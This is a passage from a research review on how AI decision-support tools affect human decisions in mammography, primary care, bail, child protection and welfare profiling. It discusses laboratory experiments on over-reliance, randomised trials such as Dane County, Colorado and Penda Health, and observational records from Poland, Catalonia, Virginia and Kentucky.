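An obvious remedy for anchoring on a recommendation is to make people decide first. Pesapane and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with six breast radiologists and 200 mammography examinations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. They secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. When radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after their own reading, they gave up a correct first impression for the altered advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

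The two percentages are similar but count different things, so they do not prove that order makes no difference. The first counts radiologists who saw wrong advice before deciding and agreed with it, some of whom might have made the same mistake alone, while the second counts only those who abandoned a correct reading. Deciding first did not stop radiologists from abandoning correct judgements, which weakens the case for it as a remedy. Pesapane and colleagues nevertheless recommend an unaided first reading, recorded in writing. This requires a full reading of every case, though the record would also help the organisation measure the AI's influence.

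### Explanations

In the same experiment, radiologists later read the examinations with heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image contributed most to the AI's output. The rate at which they followed wrong advice fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI's advice came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. Less experienced radiologists benefited most. On examinations with unaltered advice, accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided.

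The study's design may partly explain the fall. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, when they were reading the same examinations for the third time and had already used the AI once. And if the heatmaps came from the original model, they would sometimes have contradicted the altered recommendations and revealed the errors, whereas a real faulty model's heatmaps might have matched its wrong recommendations.

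Other experiments are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians systematically biased AI advice on written cases, and that visual explanations did not remove the resulting loss of accuracy. In the experiment with 46 physicians, a supporting citation made advice more persuasive whether or not the advice was right. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted right advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. Physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. The comparison sorts answers by whether a citation supported them, so the questions may also have differed in other ways, but it is hard to attribute a 57-point drop to that alone.

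An explanation can help a person check a recommendation, or it can make the recommendation look better supported than it is. When a heatmap highlights healthy tissue, a radiologist can check it against the image within seconds. A citation takes longer to check, and a busy physician may treat its mere presence as a good sign. If this is right, an office should prefer explanations that point to the evidence in the file. In the cleaner's case, "declared £320, tax records show £640, check the pay dates" would direct the official to page six, whereas "Similar to 412 earlier fraud cases" would sound authoritative but give the official nothing to look up.

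### Displayed confidence

AI tools can also indicate how certain their answers are. Kim and colleagues tested this with an AI search engine that answered medical questions, sometimes wrongly. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the experiment used two kinds of warning, one in the first person, such as "I'm not sure", and one in impersonal wording. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots' clarifying questions affect users, reports that the first-person kind can make people rely on the answers less.

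Relying less on an AI tool is an improvement only if people reject the recommendations that are wrong. Suppose a tool is right on 80 claims and wrong on 20, and a standard warning on every screen cuts the share of recommendations that officials accept from 90% to 70%, whether the tool is right or wrong. Officials will reject four more wrong recommendations and 16 more right ones. They would still decide some of those 16 claims correctly, but the warning has not helped them tell good advice from bad. A warning can help with that only if it appears more often when the tool is wrong.

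Numerical confidence scores have the same weakness. La Rosa and Beretta (2025), in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, discuss "cautious" systems, which attach a score to each option or give no recommendation when a case is too difficult. They warn that badly estimated scores can worsen both misuse and underuse. An official who sees "95% confident" on the cleaner's claim has more reason to stop reading than one who sees a plain flag, but the score is misleading if the system has no information about late payslips.

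### Forced pauses

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are small obstacles meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Examples include a wait before the AI's answer appears, a rule that people must decide before seeing it, and a button they must press to ask for it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance. However, *Is That Clear?* notes research finding that people tend to rate such measures less favourably, so an organisation that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may well reject the version that best protects it against over-reliance.

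Later researchers call such designs "frictional AI". La Rosa and Beretta describe other forms, including systems that argue for opposite answers and systems that show the most similar past cases for each option. They list two drawbacks, frustration and habituation, in which people get used to the obstacle and stop thinking during it. For example, an official may reread the file during a ten-second wait in the first week but look at their phone instead by the tenth week. Where time is short, as in some clinical work, a delay may do more harm than good. Most of the evidence comes from controlled studies in which each participant works alone with one system, and La Rosa and Beretta doubt that the results apply directly to organisations in which several people and systems share a decision.

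Where an organisation puts the obstacle matters as much as its size. A pause before the recommendation appears slows everyone equally, but in the emissions experiment only participants who disagreed with the AI had to do extra work.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments. For its main result, it compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This is a stricter test than comparing the combination with people alone. Suppose officials alone decide 80% of claims correctly, the tool alone gets 90% right, and officials using the tool get 86% right. The tool has improved the officials' accuracy by six percentage points, but the office would have made fewer mistakes by letting the tool decide.

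Two of the figures in the table below come from that work. The other two come from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer meta-analysis in which AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the results. As of 26 October 2026, it covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. The unit is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers pool results measured on different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

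| People with AI, compared with | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, people with AI perform better than people alone, but worse than whichever performs better alone, the people or the AI. In the 2026 figures, the first comparison is based on 1,955 results and the second on only 171, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself.

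Many organisations will object that the stricter benchmark is irrelevant to them. If the law or their own policy requires a person to decide, they cannot use the tool alone, and they need to know whether their staff do better with it than without it. But the choice of benchmark can change the conclusion. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians and written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A hospital comparing physicians with and without the tool would see almost no benefit. Including the model's own score shows that its advice was good and that the physicians gained little from it.

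The objection is right about purchasing decisions, but the stricter benchmark still shows what an organisation gives up by leaving the final decision to a person. That loss may be worth accepting, since a person can answer for a decision and may have information that the tool lacks. The benchmark is also slightly unfair to combinations of person and tool, because choosing the better of the two after seeing the results favours whichever one was lucky in that experiment.

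Relative skill explains some of the variation. In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In the 2026 analysis, people improved most over their unaided performance when the AI was better than they were. Both findings can hold because a weaker decision-maker gains a lot from a strong AI's help but loses part of that gain by overriding the AI.

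The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task and when the AI explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Results varied widely, and over 90% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so an average across essay writing, coding and diagnosis is a poor forecast for any particular benefits office.

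### From the laboratory to the office

The tools in these experiments make far more mistakes than most organisations would tolerate. Taib and colleagues chose cases so that the tool was wrong on 28 of 60, and Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of the advice. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but people who keep seeing errors may become suspicious, and the experiments would then understate how readily staff follow a tool that is nearly always right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, warns against applying Dratsch's percentages directly to practice, partly because the radiologists used a simulated system.

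Even if readers respond to a tool's errors in practice as they do in experiments, the harm depends on how often errors occur. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher on visual search, uses a figure of about 0.4% for cancer in North American screening, which would be 40 cancers among 10,000 women. If a tool missed four of them, and readers' sensitivity on those four fell from 71% to 39% as it did in Taib's experiment, the tool would cause readers to miss about 1.3 more cancers. An assessor would need to weigh that loss against any extra cancers the tool helped readers find among the other 36. The calculation is rough because readers miss more cancers as the disease becomes less common, as Wolfe notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), and half the examinations in Pesapane's experiment showed malignancy.

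Low stakes and unfamiliar tasks affect the results in ways that are hard to predict. Wilson's participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%) they chose the plainly unsuitable candidate. The researchers excluded those trials, but some inattention probably remained in the rest, and inattentive people may copy a recommendation to save effort. In *AutoAnalysis*, participants from online work platforms gained less from AI than others did. Experiments with professionals often simplify the job. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use fixed written cases. A doctor seeing a patient, however, has to decide what to ask next. In one trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers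 could not tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received a chatbot's assessment.

Experiments also leave out the employer. Volunteers don't have to explain to a manager why they ignored a red flag, so they have little reason to fear blame. They may therefore follow advice less than they would at work, or check it less carefully. Thirteen of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

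## Randomised trials in working organisations

A few organisations have let researchers randomly choose which real cases come with an AI system's output, so the staff in these trials have managers, caseloads and people waiting for decisions.

### Bail decisions in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

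Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, used case numbers to randomise whether judges saw the PSA output. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. The trial therefore varied one design choice, whether the judge received the output, and did not change the model, the thresholds or the conduct of hearings. The printout also listed the person's age and criminal history, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of having that information summarised.

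In the first 1,891 cases, the judge granted 705 signature bonds with the PSA and 705 without it. That looks like no influence at all. But Ben-Michael and colleagues also counted how often the judge's decisions matched the recommendations:

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
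| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The judge's decisions shifted towards the PSA's recommendations in both directions, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out, as in the fictional benefits office. The agreement rate rose by 5.6 percentage points, from 69.9% to 75.5%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the PSA changed at least 5% of decisions.

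The effect may also have differed between women and men, which the total does not show. With the PSA, the share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and the trial included 400 women.

The PSA did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two errors: requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble, and granting a signature bond to someone who went on to miss court or offend. Randomisation let them compare error rates with and without the PSA despite the selective labels problem, and they found no significant difference. Following the PSA's recommendation every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, for both missed court dates and new violent crime, largely because it would have required cash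 bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

Closer agreement with the PSA would therefore probably not have been an improvement, though this depends on how much worse a county considers a new crime or missed court date than needless bail. Imai and colleagues found the PSA's recommendations too severe unless that difference is large enough.

### Child protection in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that the bail trial tested only one judge. Their own trial involved 4,681 children and about 170 child protection workers in a Colorado county. Teams of about five workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reported families an investigator should visit, and they choose about 30% of reports.

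The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's past contact with child protection, which workers could already look up. It does not use the new allegation. For 17 months, the trial randomised which households' scores the teams could see. The model, the display, the meetings and the workers' freedom to ignore the score stayed the same. Investigators did not receive the scores.

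Access to the scores did not change the overall number of investigations. Teams investigated children at roughly the same rate whatever their score, with or without access. A manager who tracked the agreement rate would have concluded that the tool had no influence. But the children whose scores were available to teams went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of harm that combines six kinds of hospital visit.

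Grimon and Mills looked at the children teams had decided not to investigate, to find out whether the teams had chosen different families. Randomisation made the two groups alike at the start, so if these children were harmed less in one group, the teams in that group were probably better at recognising who was safe. Harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower among these children when teams had access to the scores, but the difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had access, compared with 6% without access.

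A good decision here often goes against the score. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the score is low. A high-scoring child may need no visit if the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect. 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little.

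When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings or custody in their notes, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior". The reduction in harm was concentrated in difficult cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills infer that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They cannot rule out that the score, whatever its value, worked partly by reminding workers to consider the history.

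The evidence for reduced harm is promising but fragile. The main result, which has a p-value of 0.046, is for an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit. Grimon and Mills had registered the six kinds in advance but not the index, and none of the six was significant at the 5% level on its own. Access had no detectable effect on new reports to child protection or on removals from home. Teams with access also investigated far fewer low-scoring Black children, which brought the investigation rate for these children close to that of other children, but the whole sample included only 170 Black children.

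### Offering a tool and getting staff to use it

The 0.05 in the Colorado trial is the effect of offering the score, whether or not a team looked at it. Teams wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. If the offer made a difference only when teams used the score, the effect of use was about 0.05 / 0.73, or 0.07 standard deviations. An organisation deciding whether to buy a tool needs the 0.05 figure, while the 0.07 figure indicates what it might gain from higher uptake. Comparing teams that looked with teams that did not would give the wrong answer, because teams may look mainly when a case is worrying.

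In early 2024, Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, introduced a language model that commented on a patient's record when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied its successor, AI Consult, which runs without a click. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks it and returns a green, yellow or red rating. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can leave the decision unchanged.

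In a study of nearly 40,000 visits from January to April 2025, Penda showed the alerts to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran the tool in shadow mode for the others. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last check of at least one part of the record still returned red. At the start this was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference.

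Penda then changed the implementation stage. Respected colleagues coached clinicians on the tool, and managers sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and showed how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the records. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with alerts than among those without:

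| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Penda randomised access to the alerts but not the coaching, so the difference between the columns is weaker evidence than the figures within each column. During the first month, Penda also revised the model's instructions and sped up its replies, and the clinicians had time to get used to the model. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap. Coaching is still a plausible explanation for much of the gain, because the left-in-red rate fell once coaching began.

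Ranking clinicians by how many alerts they clear is risky because it rewards them for following the model even when it is wrong. Penda had first reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, but a benefits office that ranked officials by their agreement with a poor tool would encourage over-reliance. The median visit also lasted longer with the alerts (16.4 minutes) than without them (13.0 minutes).

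### Better notes and unchanged patients

The physicians who rated Penda's visits saw only the written records, and clinicians with alerts wrote longer notes. Longer notes can make care look better even when the treatment is the same. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with alerts said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the group without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

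*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an almost identical version of AI Consult changed what happened to patients. The trial randomised 103 clinicians at Penda's 16 clinics, who saw 9,691 patients, and added no incentives to use the tool. A panel of Kenyan family physicians again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of failures, so a modest benefit remains possible.

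The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely appropriate. Clinicians followed only 19.5% in full and another 57.3% in part, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. Models newer than GPT-4o would presumably give better advice, but that would not solve this problem, because most of the advice clinicians did not fully follow was already good.

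In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two ways of judging care at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. They knew that neither plan would determine the treatment. A physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without being told which was which. The study did not randomise access to the model.

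The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. Academic doctors who had only the written records reviewed 59 selected cases and judged that the revisions cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. For the same 59 patients, the treating physicians put the reduction at 4 points, which could be due to chance.

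Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have been right about some of these cases, since they had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term risks. But an organisation that judges a tool only by reading files could easily credit it with improvements that never reach anyone. The model's comments were about as likely to move a worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them, and the workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful comments.

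### Spillover and clustering

Spillover between cases may have hidden some of the PSA's influence. The Dane County judge saw the PSA in about half of all cases. The judge could have learned from those which parts of a criminal record raised the scores, then applied the same reasoning to the other cases.

The Colorado teams also discussed both kinds of household, often on the same morning. Grimon and Mills checked whether results for children without available scores differed on days when the teams could see more of the other families' scores. They found no sign of a difference, though their estimates were imprecise. The benefit was about the same in the first three quarters of the trial, which suggests that the teams did not gradually apply their new habits to the other households. The benefit disappeared in the last quarter, possibly because the researchers had less time to observe hospital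 visits.

Penda's clinicians learned from the alerts. Among clinicians who saw them, the share of visits in which the model's first check found a serious problem fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. If Penda had randomised patients instead of clinicians, the same clinicians would have treated both groups, and what they learned would have improved care in the comparison group too.

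Randomising clinicians reduces spillover but does not prevent it, because clinicians talk to each other. One clinician in the survey by Korom and colleagues mentioned "a ripple effect on non users of AI". The second Penda trial also began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in its comparison group may have just spent eleven weeks learning from the alerts. This would make the tool look less useful than it is.

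Randomising people instead of cases also has a statistical cost. One clinician's patients tend to have similar results because they meet the same habits and skills, so 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients of 90 clinicians. Statisticians call this clustering and measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Their target of 9,000 patients was equivalent to 6,000 independent ones. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 5.45, and the 9,000 patients would be equivalent to only about 1,650. Recruiting more clinicians helps much more than adding patients to each one.

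Clusters can also be split unevenly between the arms of a trial. At one Penda clinic, the trial included 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it; at another, it included 24 without and 329 with. These imbalances help explain how the tool could look slightly worse in the raw failure rates but better after adjustment. The Dane County trial had only one judge, so adding cases could not have shown how other judges would respond.

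### When the system also assigns the readers

In Sweden's standard screening, radiologists read every mammogram twice. In the MASAI trial, an AI system sent examinations with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Lund University explains that the system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

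The trial randomised about 106,000 women. According to Healio's *Q&A* (2025), radiologists found 338 cancers and recalled 1,110 women for further tests in the AI group, compared with 262 cancers and 1,027 recalls in the other group. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%.

Dropping the second reading risked missing more cancers, which would then be found between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase of more than 18%, which is within the researchers' limit of 20%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the share of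 healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have appeared more than two years later, and finding those early may have helped, but some might never have caused harm.

MASAI changed the design and implementation stages together by introducing both the marks and a new rule for assigning readers. Its results support the two changes combined but cannot show whether the marks changed anyone's judgement, so a hospital that wants to keep two readers and add only the marks would learn little from them. ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, separated the two by having radiologists read without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could only send the examination to a joint discussion.

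### Why the effects differ from those in the laboratory

Most of these effects are much smaller than the laboratory results. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, a tool that recommended only White candidates raised the share of mostly White selections for high-status jobs by 41 percentage points, whereas the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 points. After coaching began, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by about 5.5 percentage points and treatment errors by 7.2, or roughly 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations. In the pooled experiments, by comparison, people with generative AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations.

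Part of the reason is that decisions in these trials had less room to change. The judge already agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing it, and in the rest had a police statement and often the lawyers' arguments to consider, whereas Wilson's participants had little information besides equally good résumés. Low uptake and spillover shrink the measured effect further.

Trials also differ from experiments in the outcomes they measure. An experiment usually scores the answer itself, while a trial may measure a later outcome that depends on much more than the decision. About 98% of Penda's patients avoided treatment failure with or without the tool, so even a large improvement in treatment plans could prevent few failures. MASAI measured cancer detection, which is closer to the decision, and its rule for assigning readers worked without anyone having to accept advice. *Augmentation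 or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence that AI helps diagnosis in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the system points to something that a doctor can check at once.

Penda's main problem was under-reliance, rather than the over-reliance that researchers often warn about in laboratory studies. The timing of the advice may partly explain this. In early tests, Penda sent alerts when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda therefore moved the checks earlier. Asking people to decide before they see a recommendation may protect them from bad advice, but it can also make good advice harder to accept in a real consultation.

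The Penda trials provide much less evidence on whether clinicians would catch a wrong alert. Only 42 of the 1,000 red alerts the panel reviewed were unsafe or inappropriate, too few to show reliably how clinicians respond to bad advice.

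## Records from systems in use

Few organisations will run a randomised trial, but many already store what their system recommended and what staff then decided. These records may cover years of real cases, but they usually lack a comparison group. An analyst has to find something that happened to split the cases into comparable groups, such as a cutoff in the score, a change in the law or a software fault. Otherwise, the analyst can calculate little more than how often staff agreed with the system.

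### Override rates

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, the system scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the final calculation determined the profile. The clerk could reject the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which clerks rejected just under 1 in 100 results.

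That rate would have been the same if clerks working alone would have chosen the same profile as the system 99 times out of 100. Some agreement would also have occurred by chance. HIIG reports that profile I covered 2% of unemployed people, profile II 65% and profile III 33%. Even a clerk who assigned profiles at random in those proportions would have matched the system about 53% of the time (0.02² + 0.65² + 0.33²). A clerk who had just interviewed the person would presumably have matched it more often, but the override rate does not measure by how much.

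The clerks' reasons for accepting profiles are better evidence of influence than the rate. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and also feared repercussions from supervisors. A clerk who accepts a profile for either reason might well have chosen differently with more time or less fear of their supervisors.

Clerks could also disagree with the system without leaving a record. The interview offered fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who expected the system to assign the wrong profile could have picked a different answer and accepted the new result. This would be recorded as agreement, although the clerk had in effect chosen the profile.

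Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, a protocol that estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Professionals make the final decision, but their evaluations match the tool's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Martínez Cristóbal attributes such deference to automation bias, which may be right, but the professionals could also be reaching the same conclusions independently. Castillo, a researcher who has studied the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts, and two competent assessors of the same prisoner will often agree.

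Castillo also found that the tool tends to be more lenient than the experts, which is better evidence of its influence. If professionals would be stricter on their own, yet their final evaluations nearly always match the tool's, the tool has probably made some of them more lenient.

An override rate also leaves out everyone for whom the tool had no current output. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 (79%) had no valid assessment, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Staff had not yet done one, or it had expired after six months. Records that span several versions of a tool should also be split by version. According to Euronews (2024), RisCanvi began to distinguish between types of reoffending in 2016, so an average across that year would describe neither version.

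Override rates are more useful when an organisation splits them by what the tool recommended. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that American immigration officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain someone, while bail judges in one city overrode more than half of such recommendations. The officers' near-total agreement may reflect how little independence they had. Records from before and after a change in the tool give better evidence. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites Hausman's finding that the immigration agency's release rate fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations. The agency's risk predictions changed at the same time, so either change could explain the fall.

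### A score cutoff in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft or fraud felonies. Lawmakers wanted to keep the lowest-risk 25% out of jail or prison. For anyone who scored below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the tool's effect with two comparisons.

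The first compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups differed little in risk, but only defendants below the cutoff got the tick. Those defendants were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This design, called a regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff and that nobody moves people across it. The second assumption needs checking in Virginia, because a prosecutor or probation officer filled in the worksheets and could have known how one more point would affect the result.

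Comparing defendants on either side of the cutoff shows what the tick did in borderline cases. It cannot show whether sentencing as a whole changed when the tool arrived, because both groups had a score. Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the tool was introduced. This difference-in-differences design assumes that sentences in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In a sample of more than 64,000 cases, Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, put the net effect on the probability of incarceration at about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Judges had given longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and the changes cancelled out, much as they did in Dane County.

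Repeat offending did not clearly fall, partly because judges had aims besides preventing crime. They diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they were lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their scores but also made them seem less to blame. Among defendants with the same score, the same guideline sentence and the same judge, young people's sentences were about 23% shorter than older people's. Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer than those of other defendants. The age gap looks like considered disagreement with the tool and the racial gap looks like discrimination, though facts missing from the data could explain part of either. Counting overrides would not distinguish the two.

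Stevenson and Doleac also simulated full compliance. In the simulation, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', compared with an actual rise of 4 points. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young defendants. A state that measured success by compliance would have missed that trade-off.

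The score also predicted reoffending poorly. When one person who reoffended and one who did not were randomly chosen, the person who reoffended had the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more complex model with more data reached 59%.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could raise the upper limit of a recommended sentence but not lower it. People who scored just above a cutoff received longer sentences, yet average sentences fell after the state introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than detaining someone who would not have. This resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's theory that a recommendation can change whom people expect to be blamed, but Virginia's records cannot be used to test that theory because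 the state introduced the score and its consequences at the same time.

### A new recommendation in Kentucky

Kentucky introduced risk ratings and recommendations separately. In early 2011, a court officer would phone a judge after an arrest to describe the case, and could mention whether a tool rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. If a recommendation works only as evidence, this one should have had no effect, because it added no information beyond the rating.

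Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases in which judges did not require money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. This comparison assumes that nothing else in June 2011 affected the two groups differently, which is a strong assumption because the law was about 150 pages long and made other changes. It told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out. It also required judges to consider the risk rating, which had been optional, so some of the rise might have come from judges who were hearing the rating for the first time.

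Albright used the cutoffs in the score to estimate the size of the effect. The rating changed from moderate to high at 14 points, and after the law took effect in June, the recommendation for lenient bail also ended there. Before the law, lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points more common just below the cutoff than just above it. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points combines the recommendation's effect with any increase in the use of ratings.

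The law recommended leniency on both sides of the line between low and moderate risk, so only the rating changed there. After the law, the gap at that line was 9.9 points, about 2.0 points wider than before. If the gap widened because judges began using a rating they had previously ignored, they had ignored it in roughly 20% of cases (2.0 / 9.9). Albright allowed for this and concluded that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30–40% more common for defendants near the upper cutoff.

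Judges hardly needed a tool to know that people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors were low risk, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

The data cover less than three months before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. Albright's explanation for the judges' decisions is that they get less of the blame if they follow a recommendation and the defendant then misses court or offends. But this recommendation came from the state legislature, and judges might instead follow it out of respect for lawmakers. The records are not enough to distinguish these motives. Judges might give less weight to a recommendation from a software supplier.

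The Kentucky case also shows how much a threshold chosen at the design stage can affect recommendations. The legislature set the threshold at 14 points, which meant that leniency was recommended in 90% of cases, although judges had been lenient in only 32%. A threshold of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing rate. The predictions would have been the same, but many defendants would not have received a recommendation in their favour.

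### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

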